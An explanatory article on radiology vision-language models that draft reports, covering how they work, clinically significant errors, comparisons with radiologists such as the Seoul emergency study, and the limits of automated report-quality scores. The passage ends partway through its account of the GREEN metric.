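# Safety and Reliability of Radiology Vision-Language Models: When Their Reports Can Be Trusted

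## How a model writes a radiology report, and the argument for trusting it

A radiology vision-language model is an AI model that takes medical images, often with text such as the reason for the scan, and writes a radiology report. Some also mark where each finding is on the image. Most work so far has been on chest X-rays, though newer models cover CT, mammography and X-rays of the rest of the body. The usual proposal is that the model drafts the report and a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, checks, edits and signs it.

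Interest in these models comes largely from a shortage of radiologists. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) cites Royal College of Radiologists figures showing that in the United Kingdom, demand for imaging grew by 8% in 2024 while the radiologist workforce grew by 4.7%, and that the country has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. (Mall and colleagues work at Harrison.ai, which develops radiology AI, so they have a stake in the use of such models.) AI drafts would help if correcting them took less time than writing a report. But radiologists would then see the model's wording while judging the scan, and it is not obvious that patients would be as safe as before.

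### What a report contains and who acts on it

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, sets out a suggested format for radiology reports. The report gives the patient's details and relevant clinical information, such as symptoms. The findings describe what the image shows in anatomical and pathological terms. The radiologist also compares the scan with any earlier ones and notes anything that limits the examination. The report ends with the impression, or conclusion, which gives a specific diagnosis if possible, a list of candidate diagnoses where appropriate, and any further tests worth doing.

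Mall and colleagues reproduce a draft report that shows this division. The patient was having chemotherapy for gestational trophoblastic disease, a group of tumours that arise from pregnancy tissue. Under findings, the draft listed multiple nodules in both lungs and a correctly placed central line. Under conclusion, it interpreted the nodules as metastases of the known disease and recommended a blood test. A report can get one of these parts right and another wrong. It may correctly identify nodules but misdiagnose them, or it may give the right diagnosis but get the comparison with earlier images wrong, reporting a mass that has doubled in size as unchanged.

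The doctor who ordered the scan is usually the one who acts on the report, and the College holds that doctor jointly responsible for obtaining the result. For urgent findings, such as a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or a badly misplaced tube, it expects the radiologist to deliver the result faster, for instance by phoning. A preliminary report can reach the ward before the final one and direct immediate treatment, so the College wants radiologists to archive it and to tell the treating doctor quickly if the final reading differs significantly. A model's draft would be in much the same position if ward staff could open it before a radiologist signed it, except that no doctor would have reviewed it.

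Patients now view 44% of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does, according to American Journal of Roentgenology research reported in *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). If a radiologist signs a report without catching an error, the first person to read it may therefore be a patient who has little means of spotting the mistake.

### From image to text

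Most current models combine an image encoder, a connecting layer (the adapter or projector) and a language model. *Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026), a paper on CT reports, treats this design as standard.

The encoder turns the picture into numbers. In *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025), for example, it divides a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each patch, it outputs a list of 384 numbers, called a visual token. The language model in that study, GPT-2, represents each word or fragment of a word as a list of 768 numbers, so the adapter multiplies each visual token by a learned matrix that converts it from 384 numbers to 768. The language model can then process X-ray patches and text in one sequence.

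A CT scan is a volume, so it yields many more tokens than a two-dimensional image, and some designs shorten the sequence before it reaches the language model. The adapter in *nnFoundation* (2026), a paper on encoders for three-dimensional scans, joins each two-by-two-by-two block of neighbouring representations into one, an eightfold reduction. *Resolution Meets Reduction* compares several compressing projectors with one that keeps every token. Compression reduces computation but may lose fine detail.

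Then comes the writing. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on structured chest X-ray reports, gives the step in its usual form. Let v stand for the visual tokens, u for the instruction and any other text, and r₁, r₂ and so on for the successive pieces of the report. At each step the model computes a probability for every piece of text in its vocabulary, given v, u and whatever it has already written. The probability of a whole report of T pieces is the product of the steps:

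P(r | v, u) = P(r₁ | v, u) × P(r₂ | v, u, r₁) × … × P(r_T | v, u, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)

The software picks a piece, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the report is complete. Each word therefore depends on the preceding text as well as the image. After "no pleural effusion or", the word "pneumothorax" is likely based on the preceding words alone, because radiologists often write that phrase. The procedure doesn't require the software to check the lung edge before it writes the word.

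*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes MAIRA-X, whose text input u includes the full previous report and the stated reason for the scan. Its image inputs include the current frontal and side views and the previous frontal view. Other designs add a step before the language model writes. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), a study of emergency department X-rays, includes a model whose encoder first locates regions that may be abnormal and assigns labels from 61 categories of finding. The language model then writes the report from those outputs.

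The metastasis case above shows that a line of text can change a model's diagnosis of the same image. Mall and colleagues first gave the X-ray without any history to their own Harrison.ai system and to three general-purpose models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The Harrison.ai system named metastases, while all three general-purpose models read the nodules as probable pneumonia or a similar process. After the history was added, Gemini and Claude also named metastases, but GPT-5.4 still wrote pneumonia. Presumably a wrong history can change the diagnosis too. This is one case, which the developer chose, and all three general-purpose models have newer successors, so it is weak evidence of which system is better.

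### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of data, in this case images paired with radiology reports. The training software gives the model an image and the first part of its report, then adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the word the radiologist wrote next. Over many thousands of reports, the model learns their vocabulary and layout, and which phrases tend to go with which image features.

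Developers often keep part of the model fixed, or frozen, during training. In *nnFoundation*, the encoder was frozen throughout. Training first adjusted only the adapter, for 1.2 passes through the data, so that the language model could use the visual tokens. It then adjusted the adapter and the language model together for 10.8 more passes, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of all the existing ones. The MAIRA-X developers also froze the encoder and trained the rest. If a frozen encoder does not capture a distinction, more training of the language model cannot recover it.

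The model is trained to reproduce what a radiologist wrote, which is close to the truth about the patient but not the same as it. If the radiologist missed a fracture, training rewards the model for leaving it out. The model also learns radiologists' reporting habits. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) describes a general-purpose model fine-tuned on 377,000 chest X-ray images with reports from a Boston hospital. Its developers first used another language model to delete mentions of earlier X-rays from the reports, because PaliGemma 2 would not receive those X-rays. Otherwise, training would have rewarded phrases such as "unchanged since the previous film" even with no previous film in the input.

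Harrison.Rad 1.5, which Harrison.ai released for research only, went through a longer process. Mall and colleagues describe three stages.

1. **Language.** They trained a base language model further on radiology reports, so that it had the field's vocabulary before it met an image.
2. **Matching images to reports.** They trained the encoder on about six million image-report instances by contrastive learning, which pulls the representation of an image towards that of its own description and pushes it away from others. Much depends on the wrong descriptions. Telling a chest report from an ankle report teaches little, so the team built "hard negatives", descriptions that read almost alike but differ clinically (a left-sided effusion against a right-sided one would be an example), and made them harder as the encoder improved.
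3. **Answering questions.** They connected encoder and language model and fine-tuned the whole on conversations that they had constructed from real cases. The tasks included describing a finding, confirming or rejecting a suspected one, locating it and comparing it with an earlier scan. The team deliberately included rare conditions more often than they occur in practice, so that the model would not lean towards common ones.

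Training used about 6.5 million studies and about 18 million conversations in total. The team left out a separate image-captioning stage, which is common for general models, because it neither helped nor hurt in their tests. They have not disclosed the architecture or the details of the data pipeline, so outsiders cannot check how much each stage contributes.

Report drafting in the evaluations often uses Harrison.Rad 1.5+, a larger system in which software calls the model and may also call the company's other models. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release from November 2026, mentions that Harrison.Rad 2 had come out the week before. Test results apply only to the version and setup tested, and hospitals may well end up using a different one.

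### Four jobs a model could do

The same model can do several jobs, and an error costs something different in each.

Here, an autonomous report is one that goes out without a radiologist reviewing that scan. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) uses "autonomous generation" more broadly, for any system that produces its text before a human evaluates it. That definition covers many laboratory tests of models that nobody proposes to use without a radiologist's review.

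A draft report is a starting point for a radiologist who has the scan open. Harrison.ai describes its product this way, with the radiologist reviewing, editing and approving every report. The American College of Radiology is cautious about drafts by human staff, even though nothing leaves the department without a signature. If a nurse or technologist who had no part in acquiring the images writes interpretive text, the College counts it as an interpretation even when only a radiologist will see it, and holds that nonphysicians should not produce one. That rule concerns people and does not settle the case of software, but it is consistent with the suspicion that whoever writes the draft has already done some of the interpreting.

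When the model serves as a second check, it reads the scan after the radiologist has written a report, and software flags the differences. An omission by the model then does little direct harm, because the radiologist has already looked at the scan. A false alarm takes up the radiologist's time and may lead to an unnecessary correction. According to Harrison.ai's press release, its model's drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 important kinds of finding. That figure comes from the company's internal validation, and a finding in a draft helps only if the radiologist accepts it.

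Detection models, which hospitals have used for longer than report-writing models, mark regions that may contain one of a fixed list of findings but do not write a report. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's Center for AI in Medicine and Imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists must track down every detection and sort the true from the false, which can slow them down. A grounded report combines detection with report writing by tying each finding in the draft to a marked region.

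### The argument for trusting a signed report

The argument for using drafts in patient care has four premises. Below, a clinically significant error means one that could change the patient's care.

1. Drafts contain few enough clinically significant errors.
2. This holds at the hospital that uses them, for its patients and with the model version it runs.
3. The errors that remain can be noticed by a radiologist who has the scan and the draft.
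4. The radiologist does notice them, and corrects them.

If all four hold, signed reports are at least as safe as reports written without the draft. Unaided reports also contain errors, so the argument does not require the drafts to be perfect.

How many errors a model's drafts can contain without making the final reports worse depends on how well radiologists check them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of unaided reports and 15% of drafts contain a clinically significant error, with each faulty one containing a single error. To match their unaided error rate, radiologists must correct at least two thirds of the faulty drafts. If only 90% of the errors are noticeable, they must catch about 74% of the noticeable ones. At a hospital where 25% of the model's drafts are wrong, they must catch about 89%. Any new errors that radiologists make because they are working from a draft raise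 the required rate further. This calculation also treats all errors as equal, though a missed pneumothorax may be far worse than a doubtful rib fracture.

The premises also affect one another. Better drafts could lead to worse checking, since a reader who finds an error once a week has less reason to search for one than a reader who finds five a day. Huang and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking, among the risks. Mall and colleagues hope for the opposite, arguing that a draft in the radiologist's own style should make discrepancies easier to spot. That is a design aim, and familiar prose could just as easily make errors harder to notice. Harrison.ai reports that showing a draft cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study, but this doesn't show whether checking got worse, because readers could have saved time by typing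 less or by looking less.

The last two premises do not apply to an autonomous report, because no radiologist is there to notice or correct errors. The argument then depends on the model being accurate and on that accuracy holding at each hospital. In the invented example, the model's own error rate would have to fall from 15% to 5% at every hospital that uses it and stay there after every update. The ordering doctor and the patient might catch an occasional mistake, but they lack a radiologist's training. A hospital could restore part of the safeguard by sending doubtful scans to a radiologist, provided the model's warning signals identified the right ones. Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies of model-written medical reports, judged none of them to be at low risk of bias, and concluded that the evidence does not support claims of readiness for autonomous use.

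## Clinically significant errors: what counts and how often they occur

The first premise requires that drafts contain few enough clinically significant errors, and whether they do depends partly on what counts as an error. In one study, the error rate for the same set of drafts from one model was 20% when the investigators included misses that a reader could excuse and 5% when they excluded them.

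### The same kind of error can be trivial or dangerous

Five kinds of error account for much of what can go wrong in a draft. It can omit a finding, report one that is absent, put a real finding on the wrong side, misstate its severity, or give the wrong position for a tube or line. Any of these can be harmless or dangerous, as these invented examples show.

| Error | Probably harmless | Dangerous |
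|---|---|---|
| Omission | A rib fracture that healed years ago | A pneumothorax in a patient about to go on a ventilator |
| False finding | Slight scarring at the base of a lung | A pneumothorax, which could lead to an unnecessary chest drain |
| Wrong side | An old scar in the left lung instead of the right | A pneumothorax on the left instead of the right, just before a doctor inserts a drain |
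| Wrong severity | A small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) called very small | A large pneumothorax that is pushing on the heart called small |
| Wrong tube position | A central line tip placed a centimetre too high | A feeding tube in the airway described as being in the stomach |

How obvious an error looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. In the Seoul emergency department study introduced earlier, *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, a model called Lingshu mistakenly reported a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman, but anyone at the bedside could see that she had no tube. The same model left a large right-sided pneumothorax out of its report on a 26-year-old man with chest pain, and nothing in that report would have looked odd to the doctor who received it.

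Error counts can also mislead, because errors differ in severity. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* reproduces a case in which a model found a broken left collarbone that the radiologist's report did not mention. Two of the three radiologists who set the reference standard confirmed the fracture. But the model also reported a pneumothorax on the same side, which none of the three saw. Each report contains one main error. Missing the fracture would probably have delayed diagnosis of a painful but treatable injury, whereas the false pneumothorax could have led to more scans or even a chest drain.

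Omissions may be a harder problem than false findings in draft reports, because a radiologist who reads a false finding at least knows where to look. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* found a similar problem in cardiology, with a model that writes reports on coronary angiograms (X-ray films of the heart's arteries). Two readers rated 24% of the AI reports unacceptable, against 12% of those by the doctors who performed the procedure. They flagged invented findings about as often in both. The unacceptable AI reports had almost always missed a major narrowing near the start of an artery.

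### How radiologists grade a report

Many studies use RADPEER, a scale the American College of Radiology developed for radiologists to review one another's work. A reviewer looks at the scan and the existing report, then scores the report 1 if they agree with it, 2 if it contains an understandable miss, and 3 if it contains an unacceptable one. The reviewer adds an "a" to a 2 or 3 if the disagreement is unlikely to matter clinically, and a "b" if it is likely to.

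The number rates the performance of the person who wrote the report, and the letter rates how much the error matters for the patient. Missing a faint tumour hidden behind the heart might be scored 2b, because many good radiologists would have missed it. Missing an obvious old fracture might be scored 3a. Studies tend to emphasise the 3b rate, which makes sense for reviewing a colleague's work. But a missed tumour is just as bad for the patient when the miss is understandable, so both 2b and 3b count as clinically significant errors.

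Acceptability ratings are a more practical measure of whether a radiologist would use a report. The Seoul investigators used four levels: "not acceptable", major revision, minor revision, and "acceptable as is". Their standard criterion counted the last two as acceptable. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025) counted a report as acceptable only if the radiologist would endorse it without any change. It also adapted RADPEER into a five-point scale on which 1 is the worst score, so higher scores are better, the opposite of the Seoul study.

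Readers also judge reports partly on style, so they can reject an accurate one because it rambles. They can accept a dangerous one, too, if they miss the same finding as the model.

### The Seoul emergency study

In a study published in June 2026, Lim and colleagues started with 1,037 adults who came to the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital between January 2022 and April 2025 and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. They kept the 478 who had fever or respiratory symptoms and whose original X-ray report did not refer to earlier scans or rely heavily on the patient's history. Five models wrote a report on each patient from the frontal X-ray alone: AIRead (Soombit.ai), Lingshu (Alibaba), MAIRA-2 (Microsoft), MedGemma (Google DeepMind) and MedVersa (Harvard).

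Three thoracic radiologists graded six reports for each patient, five from models and the original from the hospital. They viewed the X-ray and graded the reports in random order, without being told the source of each one. The CT scans were read later, so the grades reflect what the radiologists thought the X-ray showed. With 478 patients and three readers, each source received 1,434 ratings.

| Report written by | RADPEER 3b | RADPEER 2b or 3b | Acceptable with at most minor edits | Acceptable as is | Median length (words) |
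|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 10 |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 5 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 19 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 46 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 32 |

AIRead did better than the hospital's radiologists on all of these measures, while the other four models had higher 3b rates than the radiologists. Whether MedGemma did better than the radiologists depends on which misses are counted. It had more unacceptable misses but slightly fewer clinically significant misses overall, though the second difference was small enough to be due to chance.

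The percentages are shares of ratings, not of reports, and the three readers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. For 3b ratings it was 0.39 across all the reports and only 0.07 for AIRead's. Working back from the supplement's agreement figures, at least one reader gave a 3b to at least 67 of AIRead's 478 reports (14%), but two or more readers did so for at most nine. AIRead's 5.3% therefore consists mostly of 3b ratings given by only one of the three readers. For the radiologists' reports, at least 136 received a 3b from one or more readers and at least 22 from two or more. The ranking therefore holds, but 5.3% is not the share of AIRead reports that were definitely bad.

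A second comparison used the CT scans. One radiologist reviewed each CT for a fixed list of abnormalities, and software extracted the findings that each X-ray report mentioned. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an abnormality whose report mentioned it, and specificity is the share of patients without it whose report correctly left it out. For pleural effusion, sensitivity was 68% for AIRead and 43% for the radiologists. For lung opacity (hazy or solid areas, as in pneumonia), it was 78% and 61%. However, AIRead also gave more false alarms. It reported a nodule or mass in 46 of the 366 patients who had none on CT, while the radiologists did so in 11.

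Results for rarer findings were worse. Ten patients had miliary nodules, tiny scattered spots that can mean tuberculosis or widespread cancer, and neither the radiologists nor any model reported the nodules in any of them. The radiologists and all five models also missed the one case of free air in the abdomen, which can indicate a perforated bowel. Of the nine patients with a pneumothorax, the radiologists and AIRead each reported seven, MAIRA-2 five, MedVersa four, MedGemma two and Lingshu none.

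### How far the Seoul result can be trusted

There are several reasons for caution about AIRead's lead, and they don't all point the same way.

The preprint lists both senior authors as affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The three readers were also coauthors, though none listed a tie to the company. This is a reason for people with no stake in the result to repeat the study, especially since AIRead was the only one of the five models whose parameters are not public.

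The human baseline was also unusual. Until February 2024, residents (doctors still training in radiology) wrote most of the reports, and these cover 358 of the 478 patients. The residents' 3b rate was 13.3%, slightly below the overall 13.9%, while board-certified radiologists had a rate of 15.8%. But the certified radiologists were working during a nationwide strike by junior doctors and covering emergency shifts on top of their usual duties. The study therefore compares AIRead with trainees and overworked specialists, not with specialists under normal conditions. However, Lim and colleagues note that some radiologists may have seen the CT before finalising the X-ray report, which would have lowered their error rate.

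Differences in report length probably weakened the blinding for some sources. A reader who had seen a few dozen five-word reports, such as "Left pleural effusion, otherwise normal," could easily tell one from MedGemma's 275 words. Short reports also make the radiologists look worse against CT. They mentioned an enlarged heart in only 21% of the patients who had one, but they probably noticed it more often and did not think it worth mentioning in an emergency report. AIRead came closest to the local style, with reports of ten words. Its developers had trained it on about 14 million chest X-rays with reports from 11 Korean tertiary hospitals and from sites in the United States.

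The other models had less favourable conditions. MAIRA-2's developers designed it to use a side view, earlier scans and the reason for the examination, but it received none of these. The prompt for MedGemma was just "Describe this X-ray", which may explain why it wrote essays. The investigators also used a small version of MedGemma because the larger one was not yet available. They did not fine-tune any model on the hospital's reports. A hospital that adapted MedGemma or MAIRA-2 and supplied the patient's history might get much lower error rates, but this would need to be tested.

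The study is good evidence that models sold or released for the same task differ greatly, because report length or missing history can't easily explain an eightfold range in 3b rates. The study is weaker evidence that AIRead is better than radiologists. It supports the narrower claim that AIRead's drafts had fewer serious misses than the reports this emergency department was producing, as judged by three of the hospital's own specialists.

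### Other comparisons with radiologists

An early version of AIRead had already gone through a larger test, and there it did not come out clearly ahead. Hong and colleagues trained it on 8.8 million X-rays with reports from 42 hospitals and tested it on 2,145 X-rays, mostly from public collections by the description of the test set. Four radiologists rated each report, which gives 8,580 ratings per source. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports without changes, 73.3% of the radiologists' and 29.6% of those by GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model that is now long out of date. (The abstract prints one of the denominators as 8,680, but only 8,580 fits the percentage.)

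Yet the same readers ranked the model's report first of the three in 60% of ratings. EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs* reports that the model's median agreement score was 4 out of 5, against 3 for the radiologists. A likely explanation is that ranking a report first doesn't mean accepting it as written, since a reader may prefer the fuller of two reports and still want to correct a phrase before signing it. Someone could accurately cite the 60% in the model's favour or the 70.5% against it.

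Acceptance also doesn't show which kinds of error a report contains. For the same study, the systematic review by Huang and colleagues reports that readers found omissions in 18.5% of ratings of the model's reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports, and false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. On these figures, the early model made both kinds of error slightly more often than radiologists did. The review's text gives the count behind the 11.3% as 1,527 of 8,580, which would be 17.8%. This appears to be a copying slip, since 1,527 is the count of omissions in the radiologists' reports. The review's summary table gives 971, which does come to 11.3%.

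In another retrospective study, by Hwang and colleagues (2025), seven thoracic radiologists judged reports from several care settings. According to ReachMD, they found 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable by the standard criterion. The AI reports were more sensitive but less specific for abnormalities that needed follow-up. AIRead showed the same pattern for effusions and opacities when compared against CT in Seoul. Despite the similar acceptability rates, most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace those of radiologists.

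The evaluation of Google's Flamingo-CXR, an older model first described in 2023, shows most clearly how poorly radiologists' preference for a report can indicate its safety. In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of radiologists to compare the model's reports with the originals. At least half of the raters judged the model's report equivalent or better in 77.7% of cases from Indian hospitals and 56.1% of intensive care cases from the United States. For Indian cases with no relevant findings, the figure was 94%.

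These percentages count ties in the model's favour, including ties between two faulty reports. In 24.8% of the Indian cases, both reports contained a clinically significant error. In a further 22.8% only the model's did, and in 14.0% only the human's did. In total, nearly 48% of the model's reports contained such an error, against about 39% of the radiologists'. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found that readers' most common complaints about faulty AI reports concerned the location of a finding or the finding itself. With human reports, they more often concerned severity or the finding itself. This difference is mildly encouraging for drafting, since a radiologist may be well placed to fix errors that radiologists seldom make.

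Most of these studies had a model's developers among their authors. One test that did not come from a developer took place at the American College of Radiology's 2025 annual meeting, where the College and the hospital group Mass General Brigham invited participants to judge chest X-ray reports. According to the developer's press release on Business Wire, participants saw the images with a report and rated the report before learning whether a person or an AI had written it. Mall and colleagues give the results for Harrison.Rad 1, the predecessor of the model described earlier. Across 2,840 evaluations, the 113 participants found its reports clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

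The 14-point gap is much larger than those in the studies above, perhaps because the model was weaker or because the raters were stricter when nobody running the test had a model to promote. The test used only 117 cases, its participants were volunteers at a conference, and AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results* calls the results preliminary. The published accounts also come largely through the company, although it had little reason to exaggerate its own model's loss.

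### Radiologists make errors too, and someone has to decide what is true

In all of these studies, radiologists' own reports were far from perfect. Estimates of how often radiologists err vary even more than those for models. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites error rates as high as 15% to 20% for reports from busy Chinese hospitals, but adds that only 3% to 5% of those errors carry a real risk of delay or harm, which works out to at most 1% of reports. The panel that judged the Indian cases for Flamingo-CXR found clinically significant errors in 39% of reports. The figures differ because the investigators sampled different cases, and because a specialist asked to look for errors will find more of them than a department's routine checks.

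Controlled tests give more consistent error rates. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, 204 radiologists from 11 countries read chest X-rays, fluorography images and mammograms without the interruptions of a hospital shift. Their average sensitivity was 91% and specificity 90%, so they missed about one abnormal study in eleven and raised a false alarm on one normal study in ten. The reference standard was the consensus of two experienced radiologists, plus laboratory tests and follow-up where applicable.

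Even tests of radiologists rely heavily on other radiologists. Chest X-ray reports are commonly judged against one of three reference standards, and the choice of standard can change which report is rated better.

The original report is the cheapest reference standard, and many automated scores use it. It treats the radiologist as always right, so a model can match the radiologist's score but never exceed it. In Seoul, CT confirmed 138 of the pleural effusions that AIRead reported and 87 of those that the radiologists reported. AIRead therefore reported at least 51 real effusions that the radiologists did not. Scoring against the original reports would count all of these as false findings.

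Using a panel of radiologists who read the same X-ray avoids relying on the original report as the reference. AuntMinnie shows an example from the study by Hong and colleagues in which the original report suggested miliary tuberculosis and the model suggested widespread cancer. All three radiologists on the reference panel thought cancer in the lungs was the most likely diagnosis, so the model was right when judged against the panel but badly wrong when judged against the original report. A panel is still limited by what the X-ray shows, and its members can have the same habits as the radiologists they are judging.

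CT shows much more than an X-ray, so it can catch errors that a whole panel of readers would make. For example, all the readers considered the X-ray normal for the 66-year-old woman in Seoul who was wrongly reported to have a breathing tube, but CT showed faint changes that suggested pneumonia. A draft that called her X-ray normal would be correct when judged against the panel but would count as an omission when judged against CT. Calling it an error is a little unfair, since no one could be expected to see the changes on the X-ray. Using CT as the standard also favours models that report findings freely over those that report them sparingly, unless the investigators give false alarms their proper weight. Doctors order CT mainly for patients they are worried about, so a study that requires it will include sicker patients than routine practice does.

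A strength of the Seoul study is that it used both a panel and CT, which together seem better than either alone for comparing a model with radiologists. Patient outcomes still need to be checked, and the study did not track them.

### What the first premise requires

Under the same simplifications as the earlier calculation, if a hospital's radiologists had Seoul's unaided 3b rate of 13.9%, they would have to correct about two thirds of the faulty drafts from Lingshu to do no worse than before. They would have to correct about 43% of those from MAIRA-2, about 17% of those from MedGemma, and none of those from AIRead.

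The overall error rate makes MedGemma look nearly safe, even though it reported only two of the nine pneumothoraxes (collapsed lungs), while the radiologists reported seven. The software that extracted the findings may have missed some in MedGemma's long reports. A radiologist could correct a sixth of MedGemma's faulty drafts, bring the overall rate back to 13.9%, and still sign reports that missed most of the pneumothoraxes. Pneumothorax was so rare that missing all nine cases would add at most 1.9 percentage points to a model's error rate across 478 patients, and the model could offset that increase by making fewer errors on small effusions.

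Supporting the first premise therefore requires a miss rate for each dangerous finding, measured on enough cases to be informative, as well as a low overall rate. AIRead found seven of nine cases, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 40% to 97%, so nine cases are too few. As a rule of thumb, if a model finds all of *n* cases, one can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model misses fewer than 5% of pneumothoraxes would take about 60 cases without a single miss, or roughly 3,200 patients at the pneumothorax rate seen in Seoul.

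Developers can shorten this by deliberately collecting cases of the finding. Hong and colleagues' test set included 190 pneumothoraxes, and the model found 181 of them (95.3%). That figure is far more useful to a hospital than the 70.5% acceptance rate, but it doesn't measure how well the model detects perforated bowels or misplaced feeding tubes, each of which would need its own test.

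## Automated scores of report quality and what they miss

Grading reports by hand takes radiologists a lot of time. In the Seoul emergency study, each of three radiologists graded 2,868 reports to test five models once. Developers want to test every new version of a model, often on more scans than that study used. ReXrank, a public leaderboard that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set up for chest X-ray models, has a test set of 10,000 studies. At two minutes per report, a radiologist would need over 300 hours to grade one model on it, so ReXrank uses eight automated scores instead.

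The scores below all compare the model's report (the candidate) with a radiologist's report on the same scan (the reference). The scoring software has no access to the scan, so weaknesses in the reference also affect the scores.

### Word overlap

Most scores are based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the candidate's content that appears in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's content that appears in the candidate. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

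Take an invented reference: "Large right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size normal." Two models write reports on the scan.

- Candidate A: "No right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size normal."
- Candidate B: "Extensive pneumothorax on the right. Cardiac silhouette unremarkable. No effusion."

B is correct and A misses a collapsed lung, but A scores higher. A and the reference each have nine words and share eight, so A's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.89. B shares only four of its ten words with the reference, so its F1 is 0.42.

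BLEU is based on the share of a candidate report's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word runs, that also appear in the reference. It is the geometric mean of these four precisions, lowered if the candidate is shorter than the reference. A's precisions are 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6, which gives a BLEU of 0.86. B shares no two-word run with the reference, so it gets 0. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the candidate and the reference, even with other words in between. That series has eight words for A and three for B, which gives F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.32.

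BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so it can give B some credit for writing "extensive" instead of "large". But it can also rate two reports as very similar when they differ by one crucial word. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a 2026 assessment of a chest X-ray model, warns that text-similarity scores can be high for fluent reports that put a finding on the wrong side.

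Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, found the same problem when they tested scores on 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. In half of the pairs, the second report contained a clinically significant error, and in the other half it differed only in harmless ways. For each score, they chose the cut-off that best balanced accuracy across the two halves. With BLEU, only 19% of each half fell on the correct side. Chance would give 50%, so BLEU was usually higher for the reports with significant errors than for the harmless ones. This makes sense because adding "no" changes one word, while a harmless paraphrase can change them all.

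### Finding labels and extracted entities

CheXbert is a language model that labels a report for 14 common categories of chest X-ray finding. CheXbert F1, which some papers call CheXpert F1, compares the candidate's labels with the reference's. When only abnormal findings are counted, A scores 0 in the example because it misses the pneumothorax, and B scores 1.

However, the labels don't record size or side, so a candidate that reported a tiny left pneumothorax would also score 1. Tubes and lines share a single label, so a feeding tube in the airway gets the same label as one in the stomach. Free air in the abdomen has no label of its own. Averaging can also hide poor performance on rare findings, because a micro-averaged F1 pools all the findings and common ones dominate. A macro-averaged F1 gives each finding equal weight.

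RadGraph F1 is more detailed. Software extracts body parts and observations, marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and identifies relations between these entities, such as which body part an observation belongs to. The score measures how many of the entities and relations match. Applied Radiology's *Scientists Develop Method to Score Accuracy of AI-Generated Radiology Reports* reports that a team at Harvard Medical School designed RadGraph F1 after finding that existing automated scores misjudged or overlooked some clinical errors.

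It still ranks the example wrongly. I counted only entities, by hand, and found eight in the reference and seven in each candidate. Six of A's match the reference, for an F1 of 0.80, and only three of B's do, for an F1 of 0.40. A gets no credit for "pneumothorax" because it marks it as absent, but B loses more for writing "cardiac silhouette unremarkable" instead of "heart size normal".

### Language-model judges

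A language model can recognise when two differently worded phrases mean nearly the same thing. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced RadFact, which uses a language model to decide whether the reference report implies each sentence of the candidate report. The share of candidate sentences that the reference implies is the logical precision, and the share of reference sentences that the candidate implies is the logical recall. In the paper's test on reports from a Boston hospital, the reference confirmed only 52.9% of the MAIRA-2 model's sentences. The other 47.1% were not necessarily false, since the reference may have been incomplete.

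For GREEN, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model to list a candidate's errors and mark each as clinically significant or not. It uses six categories: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make, and a missing comparison. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

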